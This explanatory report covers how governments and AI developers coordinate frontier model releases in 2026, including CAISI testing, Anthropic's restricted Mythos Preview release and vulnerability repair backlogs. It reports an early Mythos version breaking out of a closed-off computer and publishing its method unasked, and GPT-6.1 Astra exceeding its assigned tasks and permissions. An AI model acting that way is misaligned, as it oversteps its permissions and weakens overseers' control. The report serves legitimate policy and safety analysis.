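# How governments and AI developers coordinate the release of fast-moving frontier models

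## How frontier models are released and who takes part

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. These models write software, answer scientific questions and do office work that takes hours or days, and the strongest can also find and exploit security flaws in other people's computers. Most of the models in this report are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini models. All three companies are American, and in 2026 each launched new versions every few weeks or months. Governments want to know what a new version can do before the public can use it, but they have few staff and mostly weak legal powers to find out.

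A company releases a frontier model through a series of decisions over months, and what outsiders can learn changes along the way.

### From training to later updates

In training, a company adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text and completes practice tasks well. The company can test unfinished versions along the way, so it learns of problems before anyone else does. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, described two early warnings. OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during internal tests, and early evidence suggested that a coming model, Astra, might reach the company's top danger level for hacking. Neither problem depended on a model being released. By 28 September, OpenAI was arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier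 AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing a frontier run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

At this point, a government knows roughly what the company chooses to tell it. Published rulebooks help a little. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for instance, matches the company's practices to California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice. But officials can't learn what happened in a recent training run from a document that describes procedures.

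Next, the company's own staff start to use the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats this as a separate stage, with close monitoring and alignment tests, which check whether the model does what people intend. The company sees how the model behaves in real work. Officials see this only when invited, but companies do invite them. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that never reached the public, according to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*.

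Developers also run formal safety tests. The research organisation METR compared developers' written safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found commitments to test models during training, before deployment and after it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* illustrates how the results inform decisions. It sets two danger thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High may be released only once safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends the safeguards, top management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the result. Governments have no vote in this process. Test results do sometimes stop a launch. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional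 work*, reports that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but dropped the plan because the model did not keep well enough to its assigned tasks and permissions in the company's own tests.

This is also where government testers can learn most. Developers often give CAISI versions without the usual safeguards, The Next Web reports, so that its staff can measure what the model could do in the wrong hands, such as automating cyberattacks or helping to make biological weapons. Even so, the testers start well behind the developers. OpenAI had preliminary evidence by 18 August that its first Astra model met the Critical threshold, but didn't conclude that it did until 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. The rating meant that, with the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Even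 with complete access to the model, OpenAI needed at least two weeks to settle this one rating, and it launched the model two days later.

Selected customers usually try a model before the public does. Google was still testing Gemini 3.5 Pro with partners in late July, after missing a June launch (9to5Google, *What Google has teased about Gemini 4*, 2026). Partners find faults that a laboratory misses, but the version they try may not be the one that ships. OpenAI believed that some early reviewers of GPT-6.2 had missed last-minute improvements (Keverenge, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). The same must be true of government tests. Their results apply to the version tested, and a late change can make those results too negative or too positive.

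Once a model is public, any official, journalist or criminal can open an account and probe it. Only the company, however, can see how people are using it across accounts. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page says that its Fable models require 30 days of data retention by default, for safety monitoring. Much misuse will therefore be visible in a developer's records before an agency hears of it.

Models also keep changing after launch. Anthropic revised the biology safeguards on an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, to catch fewer harmless questions. On 8 October Google withdrew Gemini 3.7 Flash from its developer studio and began automatically sending requests for it to its successor, 3.8 Flash, so customers who had changed nothing were now using a different model. CAISI's agreements provide for assessments after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots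 toward safety*, but its staff may not have time to repeat a test for each update.

### The forms of release, and which of them can be undone

In a restricted release, the developer gives a model only to selected organisations and sets no date for public release. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026 to give defenders a head start, because the model was unusually good at hacking.

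A staged release also starts with a few organisations, but it opens to the public soon afterwards if no serious problems appear. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra this way on 3 September (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). The journalist Ben Schoon reported that a limited set of organisations got access immediately and that paying users would get it in the "coming days". About a week later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page announced that the model was available in the company's main work and coding products. Two months before the launch, OpenAI had staggered the release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*.

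General release means anyone who signs up can use the model, within its safeguards. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download the model and run it.

Companies often release nearly the same model in more than one of these forms, so whether it has been released can depend on which version is meant. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 came out together in June and, according to *Behold Mythos!*, are almost identical. Fable was the public version, with safeguards that pass questions on some topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Verified security teams and life scientists can apply for adjusted safeguards on the later Fable 5.2. Google likewise put Gemini 4 Carbon on general sale on 10 November and limited a separate version for defensive security work to customers on an approved list, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent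 Platform release notes*.

A developer can switch off a model as long as it runs the model on computers it controls. Anthropic's *Release notes* show that Fable 5 launched on 9 June, went offline on 12 June and returned on 1 July. A US export order caused the 19-day gap. Withdrawing a model doesn't reverse what users did while it was available. Someone who found a flaw in a bank's software during those first three days would still know about it. Restricted release limits that problem to a short list of known users, and staged release gives everyone a natural point to stop.

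Open-weight release has no such moment. Google published its open model Gemma 4 on 2 April (Bernama, *GOOGLE LAUNCHES OPEN MODEL GEMMA 4*, 2026). By then, according to Google's *Gemma 4* announcement, developers had downloaded earlier Gemma models more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants. No order could recall those copies. Gemma poses relatively little danger, since some versions are small enough for a phone, but copies of a dangerous model would be just as impossible to recall.

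### Who takes part

In the United States, developers decide when to release their models, and no statute requires testing first. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, works through voluntary agreements with five companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI), any of which can withdraw at any time. It cannot demand documents or delay a launch. According to The Next Web, CAISI has leverage because cooperating makes firms look responsible and refusing invites legislation. That leverage weakens when the administration says it prefers light regulation.

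Three other American bodies matter mainly for their knowledge of hacking. The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign intelligence from communications and protects military and classified networks. It has the expertise to judge an attack tool, and it used Anthropic's Mythos while its parent department, the Pentagon, had the company on a blacklist. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps defend civilian government networks and essential services such as power and water. It can order civilian federal agencies to fix a flaw by a set date, but it can only warn and advise most private companies. The Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House, advises the president and coordinates the others. None of the three has a general power to stop a company from releasing a model.

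Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the government's science and technology department, also tests frontier models and relies on developers to give it access. Of these bodies, only the European Commission's AI Office does not depend on developers' permission. It enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale in the EU and fine the provider. But those powers apply only to the EU market, and the companies that build most frontier models are in California.

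### The 2026 calendar

The rapid pace of releases strains these arrangements. When Claude Opus 5 appeared in July, Axios' *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 5* (2026) counted it as the fourth Claude 5 release in under two months. On a day when Google launched three models, Constellation Research's *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4* (2026) remarked that the company looked almost quiet by comparison. Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2* described a plan at Google to move to almost monthly releases.

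The table lists the main dated releases from April onwards. The second-to-last column shows the number of days since the previous public launch by any of the three companies, excluding the restricted and open-weight releases at the top.

| Date (2026) | Model | Form | Days since last launch | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Google: Gemma 4 | open-weight | – | Bernama |
| early April | Anthropic: Claude Mythos Preview | restricted | – | *Behold Mythos!* |
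| 16 April | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.7 | general | – | Anthropic |
| 19 May | Google: Gemini 3.5 Flash | general | 33 | Google Cloud |
| 28 May | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.8 | general | 9 | Anthropic |
| 9 June | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5 | general; offline 12 June to 1 July | 12 | Anthropic |
| 30 June | Anthropic: Claude Sonnet 5 | general | 21 | Anthropic |
| 9 July | OpenAI: GPT-5.6 | staged; date of public release | 9 | Axios |
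| 21 July | Google: Gemini 3.6 Flash | general | 12 | Constellation Research |
| 24 July | Anthropic: Claude Opus 5 | general | 3 | Anthropic |
| 1 September | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.1 | general | 39 | Anthropic |
| 3 September | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | staged; date of first stage | 2 | Axios |
| 29 September | OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Sol | general | 26 | Riley |
| 13 October | Google: Gemini 4 Argon | general | 14 | Google |
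| 9 November | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.2 | general; date on Google's platform | 27 | Google Cloud |
| 10 November | Google: Gemini 4 Carbon | general | 1 | Google Cloud |
| 12 November | Google: Gemini 4 Hydrogen | general | 2 | Google Cloud |
| 17 November | OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | general | 5 | Riley |
| 18 November | Google: Gemini 4 Neon | general | 1 | Google Cloud |

That makes 17 public launches in 216 days, or one every 13.5 days on average. Only two of the 16 gaps are longer than 30 days. The true gaps were shorter, because this count leaves out other models released in these months, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra. However, several of the 17 launches were cheaper or faster models rather than a company's best. The most capable public models (Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, GPT-5.6, the two Astras, Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon) account for eight launches in 161 days, an average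 of 23 days apart.

The US government's Executive Order 14409 uses a 30-day review window. If each of the five November launches had first gone through a full 30 days of testing, all five windows would have overlapped from 19 October to 9 November. For those three weeks, one office would have had five models from three companies to examine, with more on the way. The order covers only models whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold, so the real load would probably be lighter, but nobody outside government can say by how much.

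A month is also long compared with the time between the companies' releases. Fable 5 was Anthropic's best public model for 84 days before Fable 5.1 replaced it, and Fable 5.1 held that position for 69 days. GPT-6.2 replaced GPT-6 Astra after 75 days. If a review added 30 days to the wait, it would use up 36% to 43% of the time such a model spends as its developer's best public model. A developer can avoid some of that delay by giving testers the model earlier, while its engineers are still working on it, but the testers may then examine a version that differs from the one released.

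In all these cases, it is therefore hard to decide how long to test a model before release. Testing that is too brief misses dangers, and the most worrying ones are slow to find. GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to exceed its authority, for example, probably shows only when the model works for a long time on realistic tasks. But testing for too long delays access for ordinary users and for people who could use the model to repair their systems before attackers get something similar. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may favour defence over attack. OpenAI sells these models and gains from quick release, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it, and in the same document OpenAI asks governments to strengthen the public bodies that test models before deployment.

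Safeguards make the choice easier, but developers still have to make it. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 with tighter limits on security questions, but Riley notes that these limits also block some legitimate research into software flaws. A company that holds back also can't be sure that its rivals will do the same. If a developer had paused for one extra week on 9 November, Google would have launched two models in that time, and OpenAI two more the day after.

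## Claude Mythos Preview: a restricted release to give defenders time

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to sell to the public. The model could find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them with little human help. Anthropic expected other companies to have models with the same skill within months, so it gave this one to about 50 organisations that could repair important software before then. Whether that was a good idea depends mostly on what happened after the announcement, especially how many flaws people fixed.

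### What Anthropic found in testing

Early signs in training suggested that the model would be unusually capable. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before most staff could use it, a precaution it had never taken before. The model passed, and staff began using an early version on 24 February, 42 days before the announcement.

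The usual hacking tests were too easy for Mythos Preview. Cybench is a set of practice challenges in which a model must break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview solved each of the 35 that Anthropic ran in all ten attempts. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce 1,507 known flaws in real software from short descriptions. Mythos Preview succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, previously Anthropic's best model.

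A test on the Firefox browser shows the change more clearly. Opus 4.6 had earlier found many ways to crash Firefox 147. To make use of a crash, an attacker has to turn it into an exploit, code that makes the browser run the attacker's own instructions. Opus 4.6 had managed that twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 50 groups of these crashes and five tries at each. The new model reliably picked out the most useful bugs and built exploits on four different ones, whereas Opus 4.6 could use only one, and only unreliably. Anthropic had removed the browser's sandbox, a layer that contains an attack, so these exploits alone would not have taken over a real user's computer.

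The model also found flaws that the software's developers didn't know about. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement, reports thousands of them, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's account to complete control of the machine. The maintainers of all three had released fixes by launch day.

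A test of an early version raised a different worry. A simulated user told the model to break out of a closed-off computer and message the researcher in charge. The model did so, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. The system card attributes all the severe incidents of this kind to earlier versions.

Anthropic gave the model's hacking skill as the main reason for not releasing it to the public. The company judged the risk of catastrophe to be low under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published commitments on dangerous models. It stated in a footnote to the system card that the policy did not require the restriction, so the decision rested on the judgement of one company's managers.

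Anthropic may also have given up less than it seemed to by holding the model back. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that probes its models for dangers, said on launch day that the company had never formally planned a general release of this version, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Feedback from a few outside organisations that tried the model before launch persuaded Anthropic to restrict its release.

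### Whom Anthropic told

Axios reported that by launch day Anthropic had been briefing CISA, the Commerce Department and a wider group on the model's risks and benefits. A company official would not say whether that group included the Pentagon. Gizmodo, citing Bloomberg, reported that senior officials across the government had heard about the model before the limited release. Some government bodies had also tested it by then.

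In February, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to remove safeguards that kept its models out of autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026). A judge blocked the label in March, but the litigation continued. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) called the topic a "hot potato" for officials, several of whom would not discuss it while the case was in court.

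Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had questioned large technology companies about AI security before the release, according to Torre News' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that on launch day, Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street's leaders to the Treasury to warn them about Mythos and similar models. The warning gave banks a reason to prepare but didn't identify which of their systems were vulnerable, and Anthropic was keeping the details of unrepaired flaws secret until fixes existed.

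### Who got the model

Anthropic chose the recipients and named the programme Project Glasswing. The eleven launch partners were Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Apple, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. A fix to Linux or Windows protects everyone who installs it, so a few organisations can remove much of the world's exposure. Anthropic offered the recipients up to $100 million of free use. It also gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and volunteers often maintain.

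The terms limited partners to security work. Anthropic monitored their requests for signs of misuse but did not block any, because defenders need many of the same functions that a criminal would want. Leaving requests unblocked is reasonable only when the users are few and the company has vetted them.

A week after launch, Axios noted that firms protecting power, water and other physical infrastructure seemed to have little presence on the first list. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that CISA, which is supposed to help those industries, had received a briefing but no access, while the NSA was already using Mythos and CAISI was reportedly testing it.

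Anthropic soon wanted to add more companies, and this time the government intervened. Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* (2026) described the government as limiting outside access while increasing its own use. The government reportedly objected that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve everyone. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing the additions with officials, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

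On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, now including providers of power, water, healthcare and communications. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The company said it had worked closely with the US government, among others, for several weeks beforehand. No statute gave the White House a say in who could use Mythos, but Anthropic seems to have wanted its agreement. If the objection delayed the expansion by a month, water and power companies lost a month of preparation before Anthropic released a public version of nearly the same model on 9 June.

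### What outsiders measured

Most of the claims so far come from Anthropic, which sells the model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives an outside view. AISI used two kinds of test, the first of which was a set of capture-the-flag tasks like those in Cybench. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

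These tasks test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack takes many steps on many machines. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The results were still improving at that limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might do better.

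The simulation was easier than a real target in other ways. AISI gave the model access to the network, no one was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed to finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which imitates industrial equipment.

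That last result was soon outdated. Anthropic had produced an early version and a much stronger one, which it gave to partners in April. The April version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts when AISI tested it. Anyone who relied on the first result would have underestimated the model partners were using.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, dismissed Anthropic's warnings as "fear-based marketing". The security expert Bruce Schneier also called the launch "very much a PR play", but thought that the people panicking about the implications were right, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect a bug that Anthropic had presented as a frontier discovery.

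The best reply to Altman came from a third party, the research group Epoch AI. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026) collected the public evidence and treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. For exploitation, it combined about fifteen tests into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Critics who had found the two models about equal were often looking at results for the early version of Mythos Preview, or at tests so easy that both models came close to full marks.

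The sceptics have a better case on finding flaws. Epoch AI looked at 21 notable organisations and found that the number of serious flaws they recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The rise may not be due entirely to the new model, because the organisations had also begun to spend far more on searching, with Anthropic's free credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, got five reports from Mythos Preview, one of which described a genuine but minor flaw. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws were serious.

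So Altman's charge doesn't describe the model accurately. It may still be partly right about Anthropic's motives, since an accurate warning can also be good publicity. The critic Gary Marcus renewed the complaint when the public version came out in June, writing in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Anthropic had simply "tacked some guardrails on". The timing looks awkward because Anthropic had written on 2 June that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release, and it launched Fable 5 a week later.

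### OpenAI's tiered alternative

OpenAI was also restricting its most permissive hacking tools. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme began in February. A week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) extended the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, who would have to prove their identity. OpenAI objected to a company choosing its defenders by hand, and wanted clear criteria that anyone could meet and checks that were as automated as possible.

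By 7 May the programme had three levels. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a known flaw in a popular web framework. If an ordinary user asks GPT-5.5 for a working exploit, the model refuses and offers safer help. It gives a verified defender the exploit for use in a test environment, but still refuses to run it against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI previewed with a small group of defenders responsible for critical infrastructure, also carries out the live test. This version mainly refuses less, as OpenAI did not train it to be much better at hacking.

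This approach can reach far more people than Glasswing did, including the security team of a small hospital that Anthropic would never have put on its list. But an identity check is much better at establishing who someone is than at predicting what they will do with an exploit. Developers therefore also have to monitor how people use the models, and OpenAI admitted that it sees less when customers reach its models through other companies' platforms or have arranged for it to keep no records.

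The companies disagreed mostly about safeguards. Under tiered access, the public can already use the strong model, and only the safeguards stop unverified users from getting what verified users get. OpenAI wrote in April that its safeguards were good enough for its current models, and that it expected them to be good enough for more powerful models coming soon. Anthropic wrote in May that no company had safeguards that could prevent the misuse of a model like Mythos. Each company's policy made sense given what it believed. The policies also covered different models, and GPT-5.5 was weaker than Mythos at writing exploits.

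They have since converged. On 6 October Anthropic reorganised its own programme for verified security professionals into three tiers and moved the Glasswing members into one of them.

### How long the head start lasted

Restricted release prevents harm if defenders repair flaws before attackers have a comparable model. For each flaw, someone has to find it, check that it is real, tell the maintainers, write a repair and get users to install it. If attackers get a comparable model before those steps are finished, the restriction does little to protect against that flaw, even if the restricted model works perfectly and none of its users leak anything. Attackers also have reason to steal a long list of known but unrepaired flaws.

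Graham expected rivals to catch up in 6 to 18 months, which Anthropic narrowed to 6 to 12 months in June. The actual time was probably shorter. Anthropic made Fable 5 generally available after 63 days, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra after 149 days. Astra was rated Critical for hacking, a higher level than AISI had been able to establish for Mythos Preview in April. Both models had safeguards, so their release did not automatically give attackers their full hacking ability. But from then on, defenders relied on those safeguards as well as on the restriction on Mythos Preview.

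The general trend also suggested that defenders' lead would be short. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February estimate that the length of hacking tasks models can complete alone was doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above that trend. Open-weight models are a particular problem because no one can withdraw them after release. Fort's demonstration suggests that small models could already recognise some of the showcased flaws. Recognising a flaw in a selected piece of code is probably easier than finding it in a whole program, and turning it into an exploit is harder still, but the demonstration does mean that defenders could not count on every flaw Mythos found staying secret.

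The head start gave defenders less time to fix thousands of flaws than the industry normally allows for one. Repairs normally take months. By convention, someone who finds a flaw keeps it private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a repair appears, so that users have time to install it. For a flaw that Anthropic reported on launch day, the 90 days would have ended on 6 July, almost four weeks after Fable 5 went on sale.

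### How many flaws people fixed

The best public evidence comes from open-source software. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and publishes running totals. Openwall (2026), a site for security announcements, has a copy of the 22 May figures for reports and repairs, and Anthropic (2026) gives the 2 November figures. The May figure in the first row comes from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of the same day.

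| Open-source flaws, all levels of severity | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Repaired, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The repaired share doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known repair nearly tripled. Maintainers repaired 532 in 164 days, and at that pace they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic sent them nothing more. This estimate is probably too long, because some of the reports are false alarms and Anthropic misses some repairs. The totals are also not perfectly comparable, because Anthropic removed duplicates before the November count (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). Still, the estimate can't be off by enough for maintainers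 to finish the work in a head start of a few months.

The security company VulnCheck is more critical. Its report *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, the itemised list behind the totals. VulnCheck had counted 202 in September. Over the next two months or so, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings to the ledger but only 15 fixes. The ledger also listed 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. Anthropic's own count of 629 fixes may be higher because it publishes a flaw's details only after the disclosure period ends. By either count, people had fixed a small fraction of what the model found.

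Most of the delay comes before anyone writes a fix. By 8 October, people had checked only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws, and *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) identifies human checking as the bottleneck. Maintainers are short of time too, and by May some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic's service, launched in October, scans projects for free if their maintainers sign up. VulnCheck objects that this shifts the checking to maintainers, and notes that curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports because they weren't security flaws.

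AI could write the repairs as well. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested this by having GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious, complicated flaws. A repair passed only if it closed every known route of attack and changed nothing else about how the program behaved. Few passed, and the models often closed one route but left another open, or satisfied the tests without removing the cause. Both companies have released stronger models since, so the success rate may be higher now, but these six hard cases show why maintainers still want a person to check the repairs.

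Companies that own their code did much better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that Anthropic's ledger omits repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make quietly to their own products, so it understates what the programme achieved. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning product, also repaired over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already public. That result favours OpenAI's side of the argument, because an organisation with its own engineers may gain more from wide access to a good model than from another organisation's early access to the best one.

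Attackers exploit only a small share of known flaws, so an unrepaired flaw is not necessarily dangerous. VulnCheck found 442 entries credited to Anthropic in the public catalogue of software flaws, about 0.5% of the year's total, and knew of attackers exploiting two of them. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports that the catalogue passed 100,000 new entries by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025, while the share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%. That still means about twice as many exploited flaws. The share is low partly because writing an exploit used to take scarce skill, and Mythos Preview made that work much easier. Unrepaired flaws that were fairly safe to leave in 2025 may be less safe once many attackers have such a model.

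### The government's side of the work

A software fix protects a water company only after someone there installs it. Large technology firms can push updates to their customers, but the equipment that runs pumps, ships and phone masts is harder to update, and small utilities often have nobody to decide which warnings matter most. In the United States, CISA normally helps with this.

CISA was poorly equipped to do it. By April it had lost more than a third of its workforce, and President Trump had proposed cutting its budget by as much as $707 million, Axios reported. Nick Andersen, its acting director, told Congress that its resources were "more limited than I would like". The nominee to run the agency had been waiting more than a year for Senate confirmation. Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, was leading the response instead, but his office coordinates policy and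 does not have CISA's working relationships with utilities. Defense One (2026) reported in June that federal technology managers were complaining privately that the office had told them too little about how to use Mythos to look for flaws.

By 7 July, three months after the launch, CISA was using Mythos to audit government code, according to Insurance Journal. By then the public version had launched, gone offline and returned. CISA's shortage of staff may have been a bigger problem than its earlier lack of access. The agency could have passed on warnings without running the model itself, but it would have needed staff to sort those warnings and call the people affected, and it had far fewer staff than before the cuts.

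Executive Order 14409, the June order on frontier AI, included provisions on testing models and also called for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse led by the Treasury. A clearinghouse collects information from many sources and passes it to those who can use it. This one could merge duplicate reports of a flaw, rank the serious flaws, and make sure that both the maintainer and the affected industries hear about them. The 1,654 duplicates in Anthropic's ledger suggest that this work is needed. The Treasury was already in contact with the banks, whose leaders Bessent had gathered in April, but it has less obvious standing with a water utility or a volunteer who maintains open-source software.

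The public numbers do not show that the clearinghouse is working. If it were speeding up repairs to open-source software, the ledger should have gained more than 15 fixes between September and November. This is weak evidence, because the ledger covers only one company's findings and is updated late. The clearinghouse could also be helping banks in ways the ledger does not record. The Treasury could allow a better test by publishing how many reports it receives, how many it passes on, and how long the repairs take. Even a well-run clearinghouse would not remove the main bottleneck unless it also paid people to check reports and write repairs.

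## The US federal testing centre: agreements, staff and workload

In the United States, much of the skilled work of testing models before release falls to CAISI, which has only 20 to 30 full-time employees, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. In 2026 the centre began testing for three more companies, lost two directors and stopped publishing some of its results.

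### Three names in three years

President Biden's 2023 executive order established the US AI Safety Institute, according to Axios. The institute was part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new mandate put more weight on national security and foreign AI, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank that has estimated the cost of the centre's work.

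The second renaming followed an executive order. According to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026), the order told the whole executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". By 30 September NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* page was using the new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

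The centre's daily work seems to have changed little despite its new name. Two people familiar with the centre said that it was still testing and researching frontier models as it had under Biden, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. But the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 added to its workload by giving it seventeen tasks, including evaluating Chinese models, drafting voluntary standards and coordinating other agencies. The same few people also review unreleased American models, so these reviews compete with the other tasks for their time.

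### What the agreements provide

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. CAISI has since renegotiated those two agreements to match Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. On 5 May 2026, four weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

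The agreements cover testing before and after release, joint research, and work in classified environments. Classified testing matters most for weapons. To judge whether a model gives real help with a nuclear device, a tester may have to compare its answers with secret information, which is impossible on a company's ordinary computers.

NIST's announcement set no minimum time for a test and left open how finished a model must be when the company hands it over, and what happens if the company makes large changes afterwards. Transformer reported that later in May the Commerce Department removed the details of the three new agreements from its website without explanation. A company could therefore give CAISI a model two days before launch and truthfully say the government had tested it, and outsiders would have no agreed standard to hold the company to.

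CAISI's staff are mostly computer scientists and engineers, so it borrows other expertise through a group called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). NIST announced the group in November 2024 in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The founding members were the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, people from more than ten agencies were taking part. They help design tests, assess risks jointly and attack models to find weaknesses.

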